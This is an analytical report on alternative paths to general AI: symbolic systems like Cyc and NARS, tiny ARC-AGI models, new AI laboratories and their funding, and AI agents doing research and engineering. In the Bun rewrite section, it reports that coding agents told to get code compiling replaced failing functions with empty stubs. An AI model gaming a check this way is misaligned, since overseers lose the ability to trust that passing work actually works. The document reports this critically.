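Cyc starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It then combines the rules with the facts of the scene, two statements at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. The assumption must therefore be false, and the steps also serve as an explanation of the answer.

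The rules are true only most of the time. If each held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 74%. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and even if each step held 99% of the time, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Cyc therefore gathers arguments for and against each answer and usually prefers the more specific arguments. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc would conclude that a Spaniard from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

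Lenat wanted a logical language as expressive as English, but general-purpose reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cycorp, the company he formed to develop Cyc, sped it up by adding more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. The general theorem prover was meant as a last resort, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off in about 2013. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a single logical procedure will be enough for general intelligence.

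To find missing knowledge, Cycorp's staff read ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had taken for granted. For example, readers of a sentence about a horse being led into a barn "while its head was still wet" know that the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff then made each rule as general as they could. By writing a single rule about biological classification, they avoided writing roughly a hundred million separate ones, such as the rule that a moose is not a mouse.

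By 1995, Cyc's developers had written about a million rules in a combined century of work (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). The total eventually reached 30 million rules, after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending (Liu, 2025, *Cyc*), or about $7 a rule.

Outsiders have rarely tested Cyc. *Project Halo* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes the best-known test. Cycorp and two other teams spent six months encoding part of a first-year college chemistry course, about 70 pages according to *Project Halo Update*. Their systems then answered previously unseen questions, and all three did about as well as the median human candidate. But experts had written the chemistry into the systems by hand, so the test did not show that Cyc could learn a subject. The other two teams did no worse than Cycorp, although they lacked its huge store of common-sense knowledge.

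Cyc has had some commercial uses. It flagged a possible case of insider dealing using an organisational chart that showed two people had once sat next to each other, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it was used to search for chains of cause and effect that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. Lenat and Marcus report that some of these chains led to further predictions that could be checked against patient records, but they don't give a success rate.

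Around 1990 Lenat expected Cyc to be able to learn by reading within about five years. This was the most important step, but it never happened, and in 2023 Cycorp's staff were still checking every new rule by hand. By then Lenat and Marcus hoped that LLMs could translate English into Cyc's language. The Cyc team had asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and GPT-3's translation had the date, rather than a person, touching the object. Even so, the team thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to produce its own.

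Lenat died in August 2023. Cycorp was still in business in 2025, but Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

### NARS

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) for situations in which a reasoner never has enough knowledge or time. NARS treats everything it knows as open to revision. It gives each statement a frequency f, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence c, which grows with the amount of evidence:

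f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + 1)

Here w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the positive part. Suppose NARS has observed ten swans, nine of them white. The statement "swans are white" then has f = 0.9 and c = 10/11 ≈ 0.91. If NARS gets independent evidence of ten more swans, five of them white, f falls to 14/20 = 0.7 but c rises to 20/21 ≈ 0.95.

NARS can also combine statements. Suppose that before the second batch of evidence arrives, it learns that Tweety is a swan, with f = 1 and c = 0.9. For this kind of deduction, it multiplies the two frequencies to get the new f, then multiplies that f by both confidences to get the new c. It concludes that Tweety is white with f = 0.9 and c ≈ 0.74. Confidence falls with each step of deduction, so a long argument gives a less confident conclusion than a short one based on equally good evidence.

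NARS can also generalise from one example. Given that Tweety is a swan and that Tweety is white, each with 90% confidence, it infers that swans are white with f = 1 but a confidence of only about 0.45. A statistician would also want to know how common white things are in general, but NARS leaves this out to avoid assuming probabilities in advance, as *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) explains. This makes NARS practical when little information is available, but it ignores useful information when the background rates are known.

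NARS copes with limited time by ranking its concepts by priority and working mostly on the important ones. It can give a quick answer and revise it later. The full logic has nine levels, from simple categories to planning and self-monitoring, according to *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a new programming language for such systems.

Researchers have mostly tried NARS as one part of a larger system. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) describes what its authors believed was the first use of NARS in a real-time visual reasoning task. In *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022), NARS used input from object detectors and a driving simulator to predict risks, and it could explain its warnings. Wang co-wrote both papers, so neither is a fully independent test. They show that NARS can reason about a vision system's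 output, but this is far from general intelligence.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) introduces a benchmark of reasoning problems written in both English and Narsese, the language NARS uses. The benchmark includes only problems for which a version of NARS gave the expected answer. This filter is a sensible way to check the translations from English, but it means the benchmark can't show how often NARS fails.

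### OpenCog and Hyperon

Ben Goertzel, the main figure behind OpenCog, thinks general intelligence needs several methods that help one another. OpenCog stores its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network whose links can connect any number of items, including other links. All the methods read from this network and write their results to it.

Suppose a household robot's Atomspace holds records of ten dropped glasses, eight of which broke. A pattern-finding program adds a rule that dropped glasses usually break. A logical reasoner applies the rule to a glass at the edge of a table and adds a warning. A planning program finds the warning and has the robot move the glass. None of these programs needs information about how the others work.

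Hyperon is a rewrite of OpenCog with its own programming language, MeTTa. It stores MeTTa programs in the Atomspace along with everything else, so they can change other programs or themselves. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes this as a way for knowledge to transform itself. The idea is attractive for a system meant to improve its own thinking, but the system also needs a way to identify good changes, because most random changes to a program break it.

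Hyperon also shows how much work a group takes on when it leaves the mainstream. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), the team considered using existing databases but decided that the requirements for AGI were too distinctive, so it built its own data store and language. That may have been the right decision, but it meant years of engineering before anyone could test the theory of intelligence.

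Hyperon's developers released an early version in 2024, and it was still a research platform in 2025. It has no well-known result on an independent test of general ability.

### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer, has studied the cortex for decades. He builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex repeats the same basic circuit, the cortical column, many times. Hawkins thinks each column learns its own models of objects by tracking how sensations change with movement, as *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) explains.

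His project's software, Monty, replaces columns with learning modules. Each one records which features it finds at which positions on an object. Suppose a simulated finger touches a curved rim, which could belong to a cup, a bowl or a jar. It moves a few centimetres down and to the side and finds a handle, which rules out the bowl and the jar. A second module touching the base at the same time can share its list of candidates, so together they recognise the cup with fewer movements. A module learns a new object by storing its features and their positions, and doesn't have to retrain on the objects it learned before.

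*Thousand-Brains Systems* tested Monty on a standard set of scanned household objects. Monty learned to recognise the objects and their orientation with far less computation than the neural networks used for comparison. For someone who wants to work with little compute, this is the most encouraging result of the four projects. But Monty's developers ran the tests themselves, on a task that suits their theory.

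Recognising a cup is also a very small part of general intelligence. According to Hawkins's theory, the same kind of module can handle abstract ideas by moving through a space of concepts instead of around a cup. Monty has not demonstrated this. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty as a "simple, first-generation implementation" and predicts that more sophisticated versions will be more intelligent. In 2025 the project separated from Hawkins's company, Numenta, and became a non-profit.

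### Adding neural networks

Three of the four projects have added neural networks or made plans to. Lenat and Marcus proposed using LLMs to translate for Cyc and suggest new rules, and NARS has worked with object detectors. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a "Neural Space" that connects Hyperon to outside networks, including LLMs. The exception is Monty, whose learning modules don't use deep learning.

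Hybrids are a reasonable way to build something useful, since neural networks are good at handling language and images, where hand-written logic has always struggled. But a hybrid's success would not show that deep learning is unnecessary, and it can be hard to tell which part is responsible for that success. To test how much NARS contributes, the developers of the collision-warning system could replace it with a few simple rules about speed and distance and see whether the warnings got worse.

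### Why none has matched deep learning

The simplest explanation is that the methods are wrong. The evidence is strongest for Cyc, whose store of rules grew about thirtyfold after 1995, but which still could not learn by reading. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought Cyc was promising, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI suggested replacing all the English names in such a system with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Cyc's proof about the smiling parent would work just as well if "smile" were "G417", because nothing in the proof connects the word to a face. Lenat and Marcus instead think that most symbolic projects failed because they used logics too weak to express ordinary thoughts, and that other researchers gave up on hand-written knowledge because they wanted a "free lunch".

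I think Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about Cyc, although his objection is too strong if it implies that a system needs eyes to understand anything. But Cyc's failure is only weak evidence against NARS and Monty, because they can learn from experience without someone writing down every rule.

Lack of resources could explain more of their limited progress. The $200 million spent on Cyc over four decades is about 4% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The other projects had much less money, and their methods were also poorly suited to GPUs. But Lenat and Marcus claim that Cyc can answer many common-sense questions almost instantly on a laptop, and that larger teams usually got less done in total because the work lost coherence. That makes it hard to blame Cyc's failure on a shortage of chips or staff. A lack of resources is a more plausible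 explanation for NARS, because so few people have ever worked on it. But the LSTM's inventors showed what it could do on short artificial sequences long before anyone spent much money on it. After more than 30 years, NARS should have a comparably clear success on some small task.

Perhaps these projects did make progress but had no good way to show it. Deep learning had ImageNet, where everyone could see that AlexNet had won by a wide margin. Ernest Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Cycorp is partly to blame, because it kept most of its system private. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why researchers elsewhere were lukewarm about Cyc. The code for NARS, Hyperon and Monty is public, so secrecy can't explain why outsiders have shown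 so little interest in them.

Benchmarks may also favour LLMs. Many consist of written questions, and LLMs are trained on more text than any other kind of system. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so for him a high score on familiar problems proves little. Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explaining its reasoning and identifying the source of each fact, and ordinary benchmarks measure few of them. Their examples of ChatGPT's mistakes date from 2023 and are a poor guide to current models.

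Some benchmarks should have suited these projects well. Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences much like the one about the horse and the barn, were designed to require common sense. Lenat considered them a good test of real understanding, but Cycorp never published a score, and neural language models were getting about 90% right by 2019. ARC-AGI should also have suited these projects, since its puzzles use coloured grids and no text. Johan Sokrates Wind, working alone, won its first public contest in 2020 with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written picture operations. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles at a time when language models solved almost none. Methods outside deep learning could therefore win on a benchmark that suited them, though neural systems later did far better on the same puzzles.

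A contest could help separate these explanations by giving every system the same small amount of experience and the same amount of compute. Outsiders would write the problems, keep them secret, use invented words for familiar things and count every failure. If NARS or Monty beat neural networks, existing benchmarks probably miss a real advantage. If they lost, biased benchmarks would be unlikely to explain their poor results, but the method could still be underdeveloped.

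To find out, the developers would have to measure how performance changes as they add experience, compute or programming effort. Steady improvement would be a good argument for more funding, while early levelling off would suggest a problem with the method. Monty is probably the easiest of the four to test this way, because researchers already have public collections of objects and well-tuned neural networks to compare it with. Its developers could test whether it keeps its computational advantage as they increase the number of objects from a few dozen to several thousand.

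## How far do small models and new laboratories get with less?

In 2025 three small neural networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Johan Sokrates Wind, working alone, had won the first ARC-AGI contest in 2020. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid, and every cell must be right. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

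Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started the trend in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* with a network usually called HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, soon simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, in *Less is More*. Liao and Gu (2025) built the smallest of the three, CompressARC, at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. The scores below were mostly reported by the developers themselves, on puzzles that anyone can download.

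| Model | Weights | Training data | Hardware or cost | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HRM** | 27 million | About 1,000 puzzles, with many variants of each | About $150 and nine hours in a test by ARC Prize | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| **TRM** | 7 million | About 1,000 puzzles, with many variants of each | Four H100s for about three days | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| **CompressARC** | 76,000 | Only the puzzle it is solving | One gaming GPU, 20 minutes a puzzle | 20% | About 4% |

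### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

TRM makes up for its size by running one small network many times. It keeps the puzzle's input grid x, its current answer y, and a set of numbers z that serves as working notes. One round consists of

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

where f is the same two-layer network throughout. Three rounds make one improvement step, and the next step starts from the latest y and z. With 16 steps, the model runs its network 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times to produce one answer.

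During training, the developer compares y with the correct grid after every step and adjusts the weights by backpropagation, which covers only the last of the three rounds to save memory. The network also learns to estimate whether its answer is already right, so that training can move on to another puzzle early.

Jolicoeur-Martineau made about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids and swapping colours. Each variant has its own tag, a list of numbers. TRM doesn't see a puzzle's examples when it answers, so it has to learn from them during training which rule goes with which tag. To solve the puzzle, TRM answers all the variants, reverses the changes and picks the most common result. This takes about 336,000 runs of the network for a single grid, so TRM needs more computation than its small number of weights suggests.

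Training for three days on four H100s takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming 40% of peak speed, and would cost under $600 at $2 per GPU-hour. A project with 32 H100s could repeat the training in nine hours.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the design on very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles. TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 55% for HRM. Its score fell to 56.5% when training followed the error back through only the last two runs of the network, as HRM does. A version with four layers and half as many repetitions scored 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise such a small set of examples, but admits having no theory to explain this. TRM's results don't yet show that the method would improve with a larger network.

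The same tests show how narrow these networks are. The version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes, while a version with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained a separate network for each type of puzzle.

### What drove HRM's score

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, modelled HRM on the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, and presented it as a step towards general-purpose reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The first score was lower than the developers' own result, but ARC Prize considered it impressive for such a small model and saw no sign that HRM had merely memorised the public puzzles.

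ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a series of ablations that followed the test. When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points of HRM's. The outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back in and refines it, mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A model trained this way scored over 15 points higher even when it answered in a single pass.

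HRM also learned less from other puzzles than its score suggests. The original training set included examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, though not their answers, along with 560 other puzzles. Without those 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns the rule of each test puzzle separately and stores it in the weights. This is legitimate because a solver is supposed to learn from the examples. But like TRM, HRM relies on tags, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without first being trained on that puzzle's examples.

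Konstantin Schürholt, who led this analysis, works for Ndea, a company that favours a rival approach, but ARC Prize published the code so that others could check the work. TRM's Sudoku results suggest that repeated processing within each step can matter more than it did in HRM, so the ablations mainly weaken HRM's brain-inspired explanation.

### Learning from one puzzle

CompressARC starts with random weights for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the grids, on the theory that a short description probably captures the rule. For example, listing every cell of a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible colours takes about 332 bits, since each cell takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If all the rows are the same, the description can list one row, in about 33 bits, and add a short instruction to repeat it. That instruction would also fill in a missing row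 correctly.

Liao and Gu turned this search into something a neural network can do. The network converts a hidden code into a complete set of grids, including a guess at the missing answer. Training then minimises

length ≈ bits to specify the hidden code + bits to correct errors in the known grids

The missing grid doesn't count towards the errors, so the network fills it with whatever fits the description. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its position. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes, and after about 350 it had most of the colours right.

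At 20 minutes a puzzle, one gaming GPU could attempt all 400 public evaluation puzzles in less than six days. But the network depends on a lot of human knowledge. Liao and Gu designed it so that swapping colours or rotating a grid makes no difference by default, and they gave it operations such as moving a pattern by one cell. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, though the network never trains on them. A more ordinary network, trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75%.

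All three models are neural networks trained by gradient descent, the core deep learning method of repeatedly adjusting weights by small amounts. HRM also uses Jianlin Su's rotary embeddings. The models therefore rely on current methods, though not on large compute. A comparison in Liao and Gu's paper offers better evidence for other methods. It includes a brute-force search for rules that scored 40% without a neural network, though on a different, private set of puzzles.

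Neither approach has scored well on ARC-AGI-2. Wind's program from 2020 scored 1.6% on it, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) cautions that scores below 5% generally mean little. That also applies to CompressARC's 4% and to HRM's 2% on hidden puzzles.

### Small models beside frontier models

When TRM came out in October 2025, it scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0%) and DeepSeek R1 (15.8%), a model with 671 billion weights. But xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 66.7%. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle.

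By then TRM had lost even its price advantage. ARC Prize's replication reached 40% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.76 a puzzle and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.10, according to *trm arc prize verification*. Much of TRM's cost comes from training it for the puzzles, whereas the price for Gemini excludes the far larger cost of training a frontier model. A small project could still afford to create TRM but not Gemini, though someone who only wants the puzzles solved would do better to rent Gemini.

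The gap on ARC-AGI-2 is wider. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 92.5% for a system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 7.8% for TRM. Its entries for ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, are mostly agents built around large models and include neither HRM nor TRM. An individual can do well by building on such models, as Johan Land did, but then depends on the compute used to train them.

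Later work on small models has lowered costs more than it has raised scores. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a version of TRM that fits within the compute limits of ARC Prize's contest. It scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2 after two days of training on four H100s and brief further training on the contest's puzzles. In June 2026 Marcel Siegert reported that a TRM variant scored 40.3% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $3, though ARC Prize doesn't verify such entries. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) keeps TRM's loop but changes the layers inside it.

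NVIDIA reported that two of its researchers led the 2025 contest with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. They fine-tuned an existing model with four billion weights for the puzzles. Under the same limit on compute during the contest, they scored more than three times as high as the adapted TRM, partly because of earlier training that the limit didn't cover.

People need no special training for these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average worker recruited online solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. TRM can only turn grids into other grids, while those workers have many other abilities, such as holding a conversation. A high ARC-AGI score is evidence that a method can learn certain rules from a few examples, but it is not evidence of general ability in either small or large models.

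### Laboratories looking for a replacement

Several new companies want to replace LLMs with something that learns better. They have far more money than a small project, but some began with very few people.

| Laboratory | Technical bet | Founders' background | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AMI Labs** | World models | Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist | Over $1 billion |
| **Ineffable Intelligence** | Reinforcement learning | David Silver led that research at DeepMind | Over $1 billion |
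| **Flapping Airplanes** | Learning from far less data | Ben and Asher Spector came from Stanford, Aidan Smith from Neuralink | About $1.2 billion |
| **Ndea** | Program synthesis | François Chollet worked at Google, and Mike Knoop co-founded the software company Zapier | Undisclosed |
| **Keen Technologies** | Agents that keep learning from experience | John Carmack programmed *Doom* and was Oculus's chief technology officer | $20 million in 2022 |
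| **Unreasonable Labs** | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | Yuan Cao worked at DeepMind | $13.5 million |

AMI Labs launched in March 2026 with about a dozen employees in four cities, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun wants it to predict a compressed summary of that change and ignore details that don't matter. If a ball rolls behind a chair, the model should predict where the ball will come out but not the exact pattern of light on the carpet.

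The best evidence for this approach comes from LeCun's time at Meta. A robot using the V-JEPA 2 model could move objects it had never seen before. Meta's researchers needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to adapt the model, but they had first trained it on more than a million hours of ordinary video.

Ineffable Intelligence relies on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Silver's best-known result is AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed in 2017. It learned chess without any human games, generating its own data by playing against itself on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and beat the strongest chess program of the time. A program can simulate every chess move perfectly and determine who won, which is rarely possible for a job or a conversation. Ineffable had no product by the middle of 2026, and Transformer did not expect one for some time.

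Keen Technologies also works on reinforcement learning and is much closer in size to a small project. Carmack founded it in 2022 and began working with Rich Sutton the next year. In 2025 he demonstrated a robot that played Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. The games are simple, but the robot has to cope with delays and mechanical errors that don't exist in a simulator. The demonstration showed that learning in real time is still hard, even on a task software agents mastered years ago.

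Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, founded Ndea with Knoop to work on program synthesis. A program synthesis system searches for a program that turns every example input into the right output, then runs it on the new input. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, programs of five steps. If a neural network could narrow each step to five likely operations, only 5⁵ = 3,125 would remain. Ndea hopes to use deep learning to guide the search in this way, so its approach combines deep learning with program synthesis. The analysis of HRM is useful published research by one of Ndea's staff, but it doesn't test Ndea's own method.

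Unreasonable Labs claims an early success in engineering. When asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, its system suggested overlapping scales on a lattice, like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had also published on such structures for decades, so this example can't show that the symbolic part of the system adds anything.

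Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, is the most likely of the six to abandon deep learning's central method. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company may replace gradient descent altogether. The company estimates that people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. The lower figure is plausible for language. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word-pieces, while a person may hear and read roughly 100 million words by adulthood, a ratio of about 150,000 to one. But this comparison leaves out everything people see and touch, as well as what evolution built into the brain.

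The company's current work sounds less radical. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting 10% more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable. That may be a good business, but a small gain in chip performance would not be a new theory of learning. The company had no product in October 2026.

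### What does the funding show?

Three of the six laboratories have raised at least $1 billion each, enough to rent about 57,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. Four of the six have a founder who worked on AI at Google, DeepMind or Meta. One explanation is that new paradigms need large resources. The founders know the field well, and several gave up good positions to start these companies, so their decision to seek so much money is some evidence for this explanation.

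The technical evidence partly supports this explanation. AlphaZero and V-JEPA 2 both needed large amounts of compute or data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Improving them will probably take much more video, and some start-ups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. But these are all deep learning systems, so their compute and data requirements are weak evidence of what a method that really does learn from a few examples would need.

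The other explanation is that investors offer the money whether or not the research needs it. AMI Labs raised more than $80 million for each person it employed at launch. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told TechCrunch that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding. Nvidia has invested in both AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes, and benefits if they spend the money on its chips.

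An investor can also back such a company without thinking it will probably succeed. Flapping Airplanes raised its latest $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless, a 0.6% chance of success would justify that valuation, ignoring later share sales and the years of waiting. The valuation therefore can't show whether experts expect a new paradigm soon or how much compute one would need.

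Reputation probably also explains part of the pattern. Investors can't easily judge an untested theory of intelligence, so they look at who proposed it. LeCun and Silver could raise $1 billion before showing a result, but an unknown programmer with the same idea might raise nothing and would not appear in any list of well-funded laboratories. Keen and Unreasonable Labs raised smaller sums, but even $13.5 million would rent about 770 H100s for a year, more than 20 times as many as a small project has.

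Both explanations are probably true at different stages. A company may not need $1 billion to test its idea, but it may well need that much to compete with frontier models afterwards. Founders also have reason to take the money early, while investors are keen, and to hire people whom the large companies would otherwise pay very well. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to found Core Automation, wants models that learn from 100 times less data. He similarly said that this kind of basic research was no longer a priority at OpenAI. He was seeking $500 million to $1 billion, according to The Decoder.

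Testing a claim about learning from less data takes unusually little compute, at least for language. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 million weights on 100 million words takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or two and a half minutes on one H100 at 40% of peak speed. Reading the same text 100 times would take about four hours. The BabyLM contest already limits entrants to that much text or less, so a method thousands of times more data-efficient than today's should stand out in the contest long before its inventors need a large cluster.

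## Can open models and AI research agents replace a large team?

Someone with a new learning method still has to write the code, run the tests and find the mistakes. One person can now hand much of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code or runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step.

### What one person can use

Open-weight models are the most valuable free resource. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

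The gap between open and closed models may be wider than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers run open models through outside services, which can worsen their performance. Measuring the lag in months can also make the gap look smaller than it is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for that comparison, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

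Even so, downloading an open model saves a small project a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 32 H100s would take about 14 years to do this training. Running such a model costs far less. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost $26 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour.

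Small training runs keep getting cheaper. *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Karpathy's nanochat project could train a model like GPT-2 in about two hours on a server with eight H100s, down from three hours a month before. At the same hourly price for the server, the two-hour run would cost about $32.

### Work that a test can check

Johan Land, an independent researcher, had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes his system, which asks models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to 29 separate solutions to each puzzle. Some requests present the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and some ask for a program that solves it. In three further requests, GPT-5.2 compares all the solutions and their reasoning to pick the two most likely answers. The system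 solved 72.9% of the hidden puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

On the hardest puzzles, most attempts tended to make the same mistake, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. Comparing the reasoning behind the attempts solved seven more of the 167 test grids in the public set than voting did.

Land spent several months on the system, with AI help on both the design and the code. At the reported price, running it on all 120 hidden puzzles cost about $4,700, which many individuals could afford. But the system consists almost entirely of requests to companies' models, and Land didn't control how well those worked. During his own test on the public puzzles, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. He also expected his lead to shrink as single models improved, and it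 was already shrinking when he published.

Agents have also done much larger programming jobs. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that agents under his supervision translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

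Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent translated a piece of code, two more looked for reasons it would fail, and another made the corrections. Sumner read the results and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents overwrote one another's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones.

Sumner could trust the result because Bun already had a test suite that makes about a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so the agents could run them unchanged on the new version. He accepted the translation only when it passed them all. The task was much easier than research because the old program defined the right behaviour in every case the tests covered.

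Sumner isn't a neutral source, since Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and he used an Anthropic model that wasn't yet public. But outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026), a programmer, found that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a version of Bun newer than any official release. This fits Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping the translation.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That is probably less than three engineers earn in a year, but it is also enough to rent a small project's 32 H100s for three and a half months. Agents are cheaper than staff, but they may still be expensive for someone working without pay.

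Some research problems also have a quick test. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on one GPU. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). Over two days an agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*).

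On one H100, 700 five-minute runs would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice as much as all the experiments behind the transformer. With so many attempts, some changes will look good by luck, but the gain on the larger model suggests that at least some of the 20 were real improvements. Critics said that companies had been automating this kind of tuning for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet.

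He thinks agents can improve anything with a measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. For a language model, prediction error works well because it falls as the model gets better at many things. Someone with a new theory of intelligence may have no such measure, and even 700 improvements on the wrong one would not help them.

### Choosing questions and judging results

The best test of agents on open-ended research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's input data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 for the model, rented GPUs and access to the internet. One of the original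 paper's authors then graded the agent's version.

The agents did the engineering almost without help. They fixed faulty GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team had to repair one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

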